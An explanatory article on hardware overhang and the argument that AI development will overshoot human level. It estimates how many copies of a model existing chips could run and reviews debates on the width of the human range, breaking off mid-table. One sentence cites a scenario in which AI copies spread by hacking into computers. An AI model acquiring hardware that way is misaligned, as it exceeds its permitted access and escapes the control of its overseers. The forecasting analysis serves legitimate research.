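# Hardware overhang and the argument that human-level AI is a small target easily overshot

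## The two claims and the terms they rest on

In AI forecasting, hardware overhang is computing hardware that already exists and that AI could use at once when software or rules allow. Forecasters mostly bring it up when discussing whether developers could build AI about as capable as people and stop there. Some think developers probably could not. They claim that human-level AI (AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people) is a small target, and that development will run past it to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They support this claim with a second one, that the hardware AI could use already exists.

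The question matters in practice because people have proposed stopping in roughly this region. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours, under many assumptions, moving quickly to human-level capability and then pausing briefly. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a scenario called Plan A, in which nations pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top experts.

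Development could also stay near human level without anyone choosing it, if progress stalled there. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider this unlikely because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. The systems can run faster, and their operators can copy them exactly, including their memories. Even if individual systems stalled at the level of one person, large groups of them might surpass it.

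### The argument step by step

The small-target argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The human range, meaning the span of performance on a task from a beginner to the best human, is narrow compared with the pace of AI progress.
2. Hardware and AI-run research quicken the passage through that range. Existing chips can run many copies of the first capable system, or a bigger version of it, and AI that does AI research brings the next improvement sooner.
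3. Competition between companies and between states prevents a long stop.
4. So development probably overshoots: AI well above human level exists before any decision to halt takes hold.

Nearly all of this appears in one short article, Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They describe human intelligence as "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side", a product of evolution with no special standing among the levels of intelligence that physics allows. They expect AI to pass the human level suddenly because cheap hardware will already be available when the software is ready, and because AI will improve its own design. They raise rivalry a little later, in reply to people who would keep a dangerous system locked up. If one team has built and confined such a system, they argue, other teams are probably close behind and may be less careful.

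An older version of the small-target idea concerned the speed of progress more than the level reached. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that once an AI improves itself, the process should either peter out or explode. Progress would continue past human level at a pace people can follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a case he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". The later argument doesn't require an explosion, only that progress be too fast for the people trying to stop it.

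A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let $W$ be the width of the human range, measured in years of progress at today's pace, and let $r$ be the factor by which hardware and AI-run research speed things up. The time that AI spends in the range is then

$$T = \frac{W}{r}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the range is six years wide and the speed-up is threefold. Then $T$ is two years, and a treaty that takes three years to negotiate comes a year too late. But two years would be ample if governments could halt development in a month and keep it halted, so a narrow range is not enough by itself to prevent a timely response. The range doesn't have to be narrow either, since a large enough speed-up makes a wide one quick to cross.

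### Compute, training and inference

Most of the disputes depend on quantities of compute, the computing work that chips can do. The word became informal shorthand for "computational resources" in the era of cloud computing, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In training, as *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains, developers start with a network that does a task badly and repeatedly adjust its weights to improve a numerical score. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Developers also use compute to test research ideas,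 and this use becomes important once AI does some of the research.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model on about 10,000 graphics processors and that a copy could run on about eight. The commenter added that the gap widens as models grow. Tripling a model's size triples the computation needed to run it but multiplies the computation needed to train it by about nine, because developers also train larger models on proportionally more data.

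AI also advances through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $900 million in compute today would cost $300 million next year and $100 million the year after, even if chips did not improve. Some of this progress came in jumps. The same paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the operations needed 7.2-fold on its own, which is about two years of progress at the average rate.

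Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends together. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, which gives

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25.$$

They round this product down to ten and call it growth in "effective compute". The figure is rough, and they also cite a sixfold estimate for algorithms that would double it. The separate factors matter more to the overhang debate than their product, because a pause could stop some and not others. For example, a ban on large training runs does not by itself stop chip makers from designing better chips.

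### Which humans, and which tasks

A system can be above human level at one task and below it at another, so "human level" is not a single point on a scale. The forum post *Taboo human level intelligence* gives the examples of calculators and good chess programs, which are superhuman at arithmetic and chess respectively but worse than people at almost everything else. Its other example is programs that play the board game Diplomacy, which were within the human range when the post appeared, better than many players and worse than the best, but only at that game. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because there is no standard list of tasks and no agreed way to add up a person's abilities.

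People who use the phrase, or its near-synonym AGI (artificial general intelligence), therefore have to pick a standard, and they pick different ones. Genewein and colleagues use the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and explicitly excludes the pooled knowledge of all such people. Aguirre requires a system to match or exceed top human capability and to act independently across many fields. Sarma and colleagues require performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work.

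Forecasts of "human-level AI" depend heavily on how the term is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Either could be called "human-level AI" in conversation, though part of the 69-year gap is about deployment, since automating all labour requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them.

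The choice also changes the size of the target, because the range from a median adult to the best expert in every field is much wider than the range from a median adult to a good professional. AI systems also do not gain all abilities at the same time. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current systems are already superhuman in many respects and lack generality. A system that has just reached the median at its weakest task will have passed the human range in others. Strictly, then, no developer could stop exactly at human level in everything at once, but a developer could stop while the system still falls short of people in some of the work that matters. Any estimate of how long AI takes to cross the human range has to specify the people and the work.

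### Two senses of overhang

"Hardware overhang", or "compute overhang", has two main meanings.

Overhang at arrival means that when capable software first exists, there is already enough hardware to run many copies, so one system can become many almost immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term this way and also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a time. If the first human-level system matched the guesses about GPT-4, with 10,000 processors used for training and eight needed to run each copy, the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies.

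Overhang after a pause arises when hardware improves or accumulates while AI development is halted. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years and then lift the ban. If compute per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, a billion dollars buys about 3.4 times as much compute at the end as at the start, and a developer could jump straight to a much larger model. One commenter on the forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated a factor of 64 over three years by assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, a rate far above the long-run trend.

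Overhang at arrival and overhang from a pause can each occur without the other. The first can result from software taking decades longer than hardware, or just from training needing so many more chips than inference. Conversely, after a pause, developers might train on three times the hardware they had before and produce a human-level system so demanding that a few copies fill every suitable data centre in the world. The pause would have left an overhang, but there would be none at arrival. The two can still interact, because a pause that begins before human level gives hardware more time to accumulate, and there may then be more of it when capable software appears.

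Writers often don't specify which meaning they intend. The 2023 forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that its author asked some friends to define the term and got several answers. The most common was a third meaning, that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition useless, and had some reason to. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the statement means nothing unless it specifies how good the methods are.

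The confusion developed as the term took on a second meaning. Yudkowsky was using "hardware overhang" by 2008, when he observed that processors ran at two billion cycles a second while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued that AI developed later would arrive more abruptly, mainly because hardware would be abundant. Sandberg used the term in a blog post on their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide readership. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he counted spare hardware among the reasons to expect a fast or medium "takeoff", his word for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts kept to that sense in its 2018 definition. In March 2023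 an open letter called for a moratorium, drawing more than 33,000 signatures according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), and the term entered the debate over pausing. By that September AI Impacts was using "overhang" for how far leading developers could quickly scale up if the rules allowed it. Bostrom now also uses the term in this sense. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that he lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

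### What data can test

Of these terms, the width of the human range is the easiest to measure. Computers have gone from beginner to champion in several games, and historians can count the years it took. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* puts backgammon at about two decades. These counts cannot show whether general AI will follow the same pattern.

Analysts can also estimate much of what the hardware premise depends on, including how many chips exist, what they cost and how many a current model needs. But they can only extrapolate how many a future human-level system will need.

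There is less evidence about AI-run research, so forecasters rely on models. AI help speeds research up, but each advance tends to take more effort than the last. Genewein and colleagues point out that the long-run result depends on the difference between these two rates, which is hard to measure reliably early in the process. A model can show what follows from a given pair of rates, but forecasters have to supply the rates themselves.

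There is only partial evidence about what happens after a pause. Chip prices and sales are well documented, but *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that history offers a close analogue, which would be a technology with an input like training compute that grew over time until some outside force imposed a pause.

The premise about competition is even harder to assess, because it concerns what companies and governments would do in a situation none of them has faced. Past moratoria offer some evidence, and game theory offers models whose results depend on their inputs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In this model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational under more conditions. The states race when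 both are sure that superintelligence can be built and judge the harm from a catastrophe to be low enough.

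## How existing hardware can turn one system into many

### Why a late arrival would be more abrupt

The case for overhang at arrival grew out of a dispute over whether hardware or software was holding AI back. According to Shulman and Sandberg, futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within several decades, and software for human-level AI to follow within about two more, so that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly attacked the second step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to write intelligent software for it. Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would follow if the critics were right.

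Sandberg partly agreed with the critics. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he wrote that computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to run one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten years.

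In the argument's first case, hardware is the bottleneck, so researchers build a human-level system as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. The system fills their biggest computer, and they can add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware. In the second case, software is the bottleneck. Hardware keeps getting cheaper long after a human-level system could have run on an affordable machine, but nobody knows how to write the program. When somebody works it out, the same budget pays for enough hardware to run many copies, or a faster or bigger version.

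The size of the surplus depends on the wait. If the software comes $L$ years after hardware for one copy became affordable, and compute per dollar grows by a factor $g$ each year, the number of copies that the original budget can run on the first day is

$$n = g^{L}.$$

At the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues use, a ten-year wait gives 58 copies and a twenty-year wait about 3,300.

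Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect human-level AI to come late and its consequences to come very fast. Optimists should expect it early, followed by growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware. He found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. He also thought the late case more dangerous, because after decades of disappointing results few institutions would be prepared for a sudden success. He mentioned deliberately slowing the improvement of chips as one remedy, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

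Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* that, on fast enough machines, the first human-level software might think far more quickly than people from the start. They expected the number of copies to grow until the work of one more copy was worth less than the computing it needed, or to grow by other means, such as AIs hacking into computers. The economic limit implies that copies would spread onto hardware that already has other users, as long as the copies can outbid them.

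Modern AI has weakened one part of the 2010 argument. In the hardware-limited case, Sandberg assumed that running the first system would strain the researchers' budget. With neural networks, training strains the budget instead, so there can be an overhang even if the first system arrives early. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about hardware freed when training ends.

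### How many copies a training cluster could run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's $N$ weights, or about $2N$ operations in total. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this figure. If a model activates only some of its weights for each token, $N$ counts only those. In training, the computer does the same calculation for each token, then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about $4N$ more operations. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations, which is a standard rule of thumb.

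A cluster that finishes the job in time $T$ must perform $6ND/T$ operations a second. If its owner then sets it to generating text with the finished model, its output in tokens per second is

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}.$$

The number of copies that the training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size. A model ten times larger needs a cluster ten times more powerful to train on the same data in the same time, and each copy needs ten times as much computing power to run.

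If $D$ is 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3 models, and $T$ is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. Epoch AI uses a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or a little over eight tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, the cluster can run about 520,000 copies. Working around the clock, they would produce 450 billion tokens a day, equal to the thinking of 1.9 million people over an eight-hour day at Epoch AI's speed.

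The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) made a similar estimate from the speed of actual chips. One H100, a widely used Nvidia processor for AI, could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and Meta trained that model on a cluster of about 24,000 of these processors. Together they could produce 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each. The formula gives the same output, instead of 5.2 million tokens a second, if the training run lasts eleven days rather than a hundred, because a bigger cluster trains the model sooner and can run more copies afterwards.

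Both figures are also far above the 1,250 copies from the guesses about GPT-4, because what counts as a copy is different. The 1,250 figure is the number of times the model's weights fit into the cluster's memory. But processors that hold one set of weights can write many separate texts at once, and in the Llama 3 example a single H100 writes 50. The number of simultaneous texts matters more for how much work the system can do.

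Operators can run fewer copies at higher speed. The post mentions an accelerator from the company Groq that generated 300 tokens a second for a single copy. At that speed, 5.2 million tokens a second would support about 17,000 copies, each thinking some 35 times faster than a person. But ordinary processors are less efficient when they serve few texts at once, and a developer might not own many of the fast chips, which are a different product. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. That projection relies on large gains in algorithmic efficiency during the same year.

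### What changes the count

The formula $3D/T$ holds only if chips are as efficient at generating text as at training, and they are usually less efficient. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory, which can take longer than the calculations. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed. If the example cluster reached 40% in training but only 10% afterwards, it would run 130,000 copies instead of 520,000. Operators can recover some of this loss by storing numbers less precisely, since many chips process these numbers faster.

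Long tasks make the memory problem worse. A model keeps a record of what it has read and written and consults it for each new token. An AI engineer that has worked on a program for days may need a very long record, which takes up memory that other copies could have used. Epoch AI notes that for long texts memory speed is usually the limit, and that a better estimate might count a company's total memory bandwidth as well as its operations per second.

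Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, adds computation that $6ND$ leaves out when $D$ counts only the original text. A developer that doubles its training compute this way by using twice the hardware for the same time can later run twice as many copies, but if it uses the same cluster for twice as long, the number of copies stays the same.

The largest correction is probably for reasoning. Current models write long chains of intermediate thought before they answer, so one of their tokens may be worth much less than a token of human thinking. Epoch AI looked at software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR had timed with human programmers, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the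 example cluster does the daily work of 56,000 to 560,000 people instead of 1.9 million. The first system to match top experts might need even more tokens. If it reached that level only by thinking at enormous length, AI work at expert level would be scarce at first, although less demanding AI work would be plentiful.

Epoch AI combined such considerations for OpenAI in late 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many H100s) for running models, and that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. Counting by thinking speed gave about 80 million workers, and counting by METR's tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at what a human brain performs, gave only about 100,000. These figures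 cover only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and the central estimate is not precise, but even the lowest estimate is a very large workforce for one company. The conclusion would fail if the first human-level system needed thousands of times more computing per task than GPT-5 did.

### Attempts to measure an overhang

Chess is one of the few fields in which anyone has measured how long sufficient hardware existed before the software to use it. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a forum user named hippke, estimates how much hardware a modern program would have needed to match him. hippke had Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, play 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs, then matched each speed to past processors. Stockfish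 8 played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of about 2,850, with no more computing power than a desktop computer had in 1994.

That date turned out to be too early. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke used Stockfish's recorded speeds on old processors instead of a general rating of processor speed, which moved the date to 1997. The programs people actually ran on home computers reached Kasparov's level around 2006, so ordinary computers were good enough roughly nine years before the software was. Nobody could have known this in 1997, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility of an unnoticed overhang.

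The experiment shows that a 1997 computer could have run Stockfish 8, not that programmers in 1997 could have written it. Its development depended partly on later hardware, which developers use to test changes by playing thousands of fast games. The result also depends on the type of program. hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks, as today's leading AI systems are, lose more strength on slow machines, and that old computers may lack the memory to run such chess programs at all.

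In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke separated the contributions of hardware and software to progress in computer chess. He found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing as the 2021 version to play equally well. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period, which accounted for between 30% and 50% of the gain in playing strength. Because of better software, the computing needed for the same level of play fell about 1.5-fold a year, half the threefold rate that researchers estimate for training modern AI.

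Spare hardware might also make the first system smarter, but in the chess data, extra computing on a fixed program helped much more at low levels than at high ones. When Stockfish 8 went from considering about 4,300 positions per move to 8,500, it gained 335 points, the difference between a strong club player and a master. When it went from 8.7 million positions to 17.5 million, it gained only 14. Other tasks may have a different curve, but a million times more hardware need not make performance anywhere near a million times better.

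In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones looked for an overhang of money. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing to train, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. Any of them could have paid $1 billion for a system a hundred times larger in scale, and he expected GPT-3 to set off such projects within months. He also listed possible obstacles. Training GPT-3 used the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase at once could have exhausted the supply of chips. Engineers also had yet to connect hundreds of thousands of processors into one machine.

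No such project had appeared nine months later, and Jones acknowledged that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. By 2026, however, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and taking most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The gap Jones described between what companies could spend and what they did spend has mostly closed, but the hardware they bought is now available for whatever system comes next.

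### The hardware in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI processors equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that data centres were running perhaps 12 to 16 million of them. The total roughly tripled during 2025, and spending plans suggested similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of the largest developers at the end of 2025.

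| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these come to about 6.1 million, between two fifths and half of what was running. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and many other uses. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. Less is known about the other companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish such figures every two weeks. Its sample disclosure, which uses invented numbers to illustrate the format, has 64% going to research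 that improves capabilities, 19% to customers and 7% idle.

Very little of this hardware is idle, which is an obvious objection to the idea that the world is full of spare machines. Chips were hard to get for most of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI processor had risen about 30% during the year. Almost all new capacity went to buyers who signed contracts of up to five years, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on the chip rental market.

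The shortage eased in November. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the same report, contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 processors fell 10% in a month, the first such fall on record for most contract types. An investor's newsletter, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026), adds that SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters from about $15 per processor-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 older chips. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some start-ups have begun to sublet processors that sit idle between training runs. SemiAnalysis attributes the lower prices to new supply and says demand is still strong. Even at $10 an hour, prices do not suggest a large stock of unused processors.

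But overhang at arrival doesn't require idle chips, because a company that serves customers with one model can load a better one onto the same processors, as it does with each release. If OpenAI's share of compute for serving users was still about half at the end of 2025, it was using nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents to serve them. It could also take chips away from customers for its own purposes, though it would lose revenue and might break contracts. Developers already move computing between serving users and their own work. According to 凤凰网, Elon Musk said that SpaceX wanted to rent outside chips to run Grok for users so that it could devote its Colossus 2 data centre entirely to training.

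Hardware for running copies of a system is easier to rent than the general shortage suggests. According to Musk, rental prices have been falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 processors without fast connections, while large, tightly connected clusters are still getting more expensive. Training a leading model takes a large, tightly connected cluster, but copies of it can run on the clusters that are getting cheaper, because each copy needs only a small group of processors and the groups hardly have to communicate.

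How quickly a developer could expand beyond its own chips depends on contracts. Parekh reports that either side can end SpaceX's leases with 90 days' notice, but chips under five-year agreements would become available only if their current users chose to sublet them. A company with human-level AI could offer those users a lot of money to do so. Epoch AI put the cost of having GPT-5 do an hour of a programmer's work at $1 to $10, when the programmer might earn $50 to $100. As long as a similar margin lasted, the company would be far from Salamon and Bostrom's economic limit and could outbid many current users for chips to run more copies.

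On this evidence, the hardware half of the small-target argument holds up well for 2026. If a human-level system cost about as much to run as current models, its developer would already have enough hardware for hundreds of thousands of copies, and probably millions. The suggestion of a sudden jump from one system to many is weaker, because data centres are already full of models that do some of the same work, and human-level copies would replace those. The post about Llama 3 also concedes that if a group of less capable models can reach human level together, human-level AI will come earlier and each instance will use more hardware, which leaves a smaller overhang when it arrives.

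### Why many copies are not one smarter system

A million copies of a competent engineer could do a great deal of engineering, but they might not be able to do what no engineer can. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts that they could, through what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many minds divide up a task and together far outperform any existing group. Several readers disagreed. One asked whether 100,000 copies of GPT-4 would be as smart as a model three generations later, and said that combining copies had so far brought only modest gains. That judgement was about the models of 2024, but the reasons for doubt apply more generally.

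Some work has to happen in order. If a fraction $s$ of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, then $n$ workers can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a million copies would finish less than ten times as fast as one copy. Faster copies can shorten the sequential part, which is why Salamon and Bostrom listed speed separately from copying. Speed helps only where the delay comes from thinking.

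Adding copies also helps less when a problem is beyond each individual copy. If a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, a thousand independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time, provided that someone can recognise a correct proof. If a copy has no chance, more attempts don't help. And attempts by identical copies are not fully independent, because the copies share the same blind spots. Two of the post's readers pointed out that a thousand different human specialists might cover more ground than a thousand instances of one model.

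Copies can learn from one another more easily than people, who have to teach one another by talking and writing. Another reader described a system in which millions of copies send back the unusual or difficult cases from their ordinary work. A central cluster trains on those cases and distributes the updated weights, so that within hours every copy has learned what any of them found out. A sceptic replied that training a model on one subject tends to make it slightly worse at others, so a fleet might do better to split into specialists, which could no longer share all their updates. Neither side had evidence from anything close to human-level AI, and they disagreed partly about how much efficiency such sharing would lose.

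Using the spare hardware to make one system more capable is slower than using it to run more copies. Letting a copy think for longer takes no preparation, but the returns may diminish, as they did in chess. Making the network larger usually requires another training run, which takes weeks or months and uses the hardware that would otherwise run copies.

Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 reason for expecting a large overhang is also a reason to expect less from the copies when they do AI research. They expected software to be late because adding researchers does little to speed up insights and experiments. If they were right about human researchers, a million AI researchers would also spend much of their time waiting for results.

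## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

### The village idiot and Einstein

If a million copies of a human-level system cannot do everything that one smarter system could, the risk of overshooting depends more on how soon the smarter system follows. According to the narrow-band argument, it follows almost at once, because the difference in ability between the least and most able people is small compared with the progress AI must make to match either.

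Bostrom gave this idea its best-known image in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station" and described researchers working for many years to build AI as clever as a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match a "village idiot". A few moments later, the AI surpasses Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist.

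As evidence, he argued that Witten's brain is basically the same as that of Kanzi, a bonobo that had learned 200 symbols, only larger and perhaps wired a little differently. The differences cannot be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only 250,000 generations have passed since humans and bonobos last shared an ancestor. He concluded that a few minor changes were enough to get from an ape to a physicist, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could also have enormous effects.

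Yudkowsky had drawn the same picture earlier. *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, describes a diagram in which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end of a long line that extends towards minds the size of planets. The village idiot and Einstein are almost touching. Yudkowsky pointed out that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was cleverer. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to his own childhood reading of science fiction, while admitting that fiction is not evidence.

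The diagram can mean that there is a great deal of room above Einstein, or that AI will get from the village idiot to Einstein quickly. The small-target argument needs the claim about speed, which doesn't follow from the claim about room. There could be a great deal of room above Einstein even if AI took a century to get from the village idiot to him.

### What similar brains can show

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. She imagined a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some travel at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow rocket car may just be a fast one with a broken fuel tank, so someone whose first car is about to match the slowest may still be far from matching the fastest. Repairing the tank takes an afternoon, while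 getting from the first cars to rocket cars takes something like two centuries. Similarly, a person of very low ability may have nearly the whole design of a genius with some parts not working, while an AI that performs equally badly has no such design to repair. Grace added that the brains of dead and living people are also very similar, yet AI passed the ability level of a dead person long ago and did not quickly reach that of a living one.

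She also gave a reason why people would differ in ability regardless of how hard brains are to improve. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from these mutations, the balance between the two processes determines how much people vary, and the variation is weak evidence of how hard it is to design something better. Her argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it isn't evidence that the crossing will be slow.

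A small difference between brains can also make a large difference to results. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. These people had already chosen the field, so most were probably above average to begin with. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. It is unclear how much of such gaps comes from ability and how much from training, which matters because an AI developer can buy training.

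Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) accepts that small changes to a brain can have huge effects, and calls Yudkowsky's comparison one of the strongest arguments for a sudden takeoff. But it disputes some of the evolutionary evidence. The human part looks easy because people took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons, after mammals had taken 20 million years to get from horned cattle to spear-carrying hominids. But for most of those 20 million years, natural selection was mainly improving traits other than intelligence. Our ancestors' brains had also reached their full size, four times that of a chimpanzee's, before language, cooking or farming appeared, so much of what separates Witten from Kanzi is culture, which accumulates slowly.

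The essay predicts that AI will need years, if not decades, to get from human level to being significantly smarter than all of humanity combined, because the improvement is immense in absolute terms and hardware limits it. It allows that the transition could be faster if hardware had become many orders of magnitude more efficient. A large hardware overhang when human-level AI arrives would also weaken the hardware limit.

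### Whether intelligence has a scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejected the line itself, whereas Hofstadter had objected to Einstein's place on it. Kelly argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which few people could do. He therefore considered "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He expected engineers to build many kinds of mind, each better than people in some respects. He compared this to the way machines collectively outdo human bodies, though no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He also thought every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist.

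The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more exact version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Any single score for general intelligence depends on the weight given to each task, so one reasonable weighting might give a system 3.56 and another a very different number. They note that claims that intelligence is growing exponentially also need such a score, because otherwise there is nothing to plot against time.

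Brain size shows how the choice of scale can change which gap looks larger. The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares animals by a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (five units against two). Yudkowsky's drawing and Hofstadter's correction both depend on a similar choice of scale, and neither writer had a measurement to settle it.

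Kelly concludes more than his argument supports. A system that does better than another at every task comes out ahead however anyone weights the tasks, so superintelligence, in the sense of far exceeding the best people at nearly all intellectual work, doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. His argument does undermine any claim about the distance between village idiots and Einsteins in general. But on a single task with an agreed scoring method, both that distance and the time AI takes to cover it can be measured.

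### How long past crossings took

AI Impacts has identified when AI crossed the human range on five tasks. An independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, used a similar method for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

| Task | AI at beginner level | AI at or near top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
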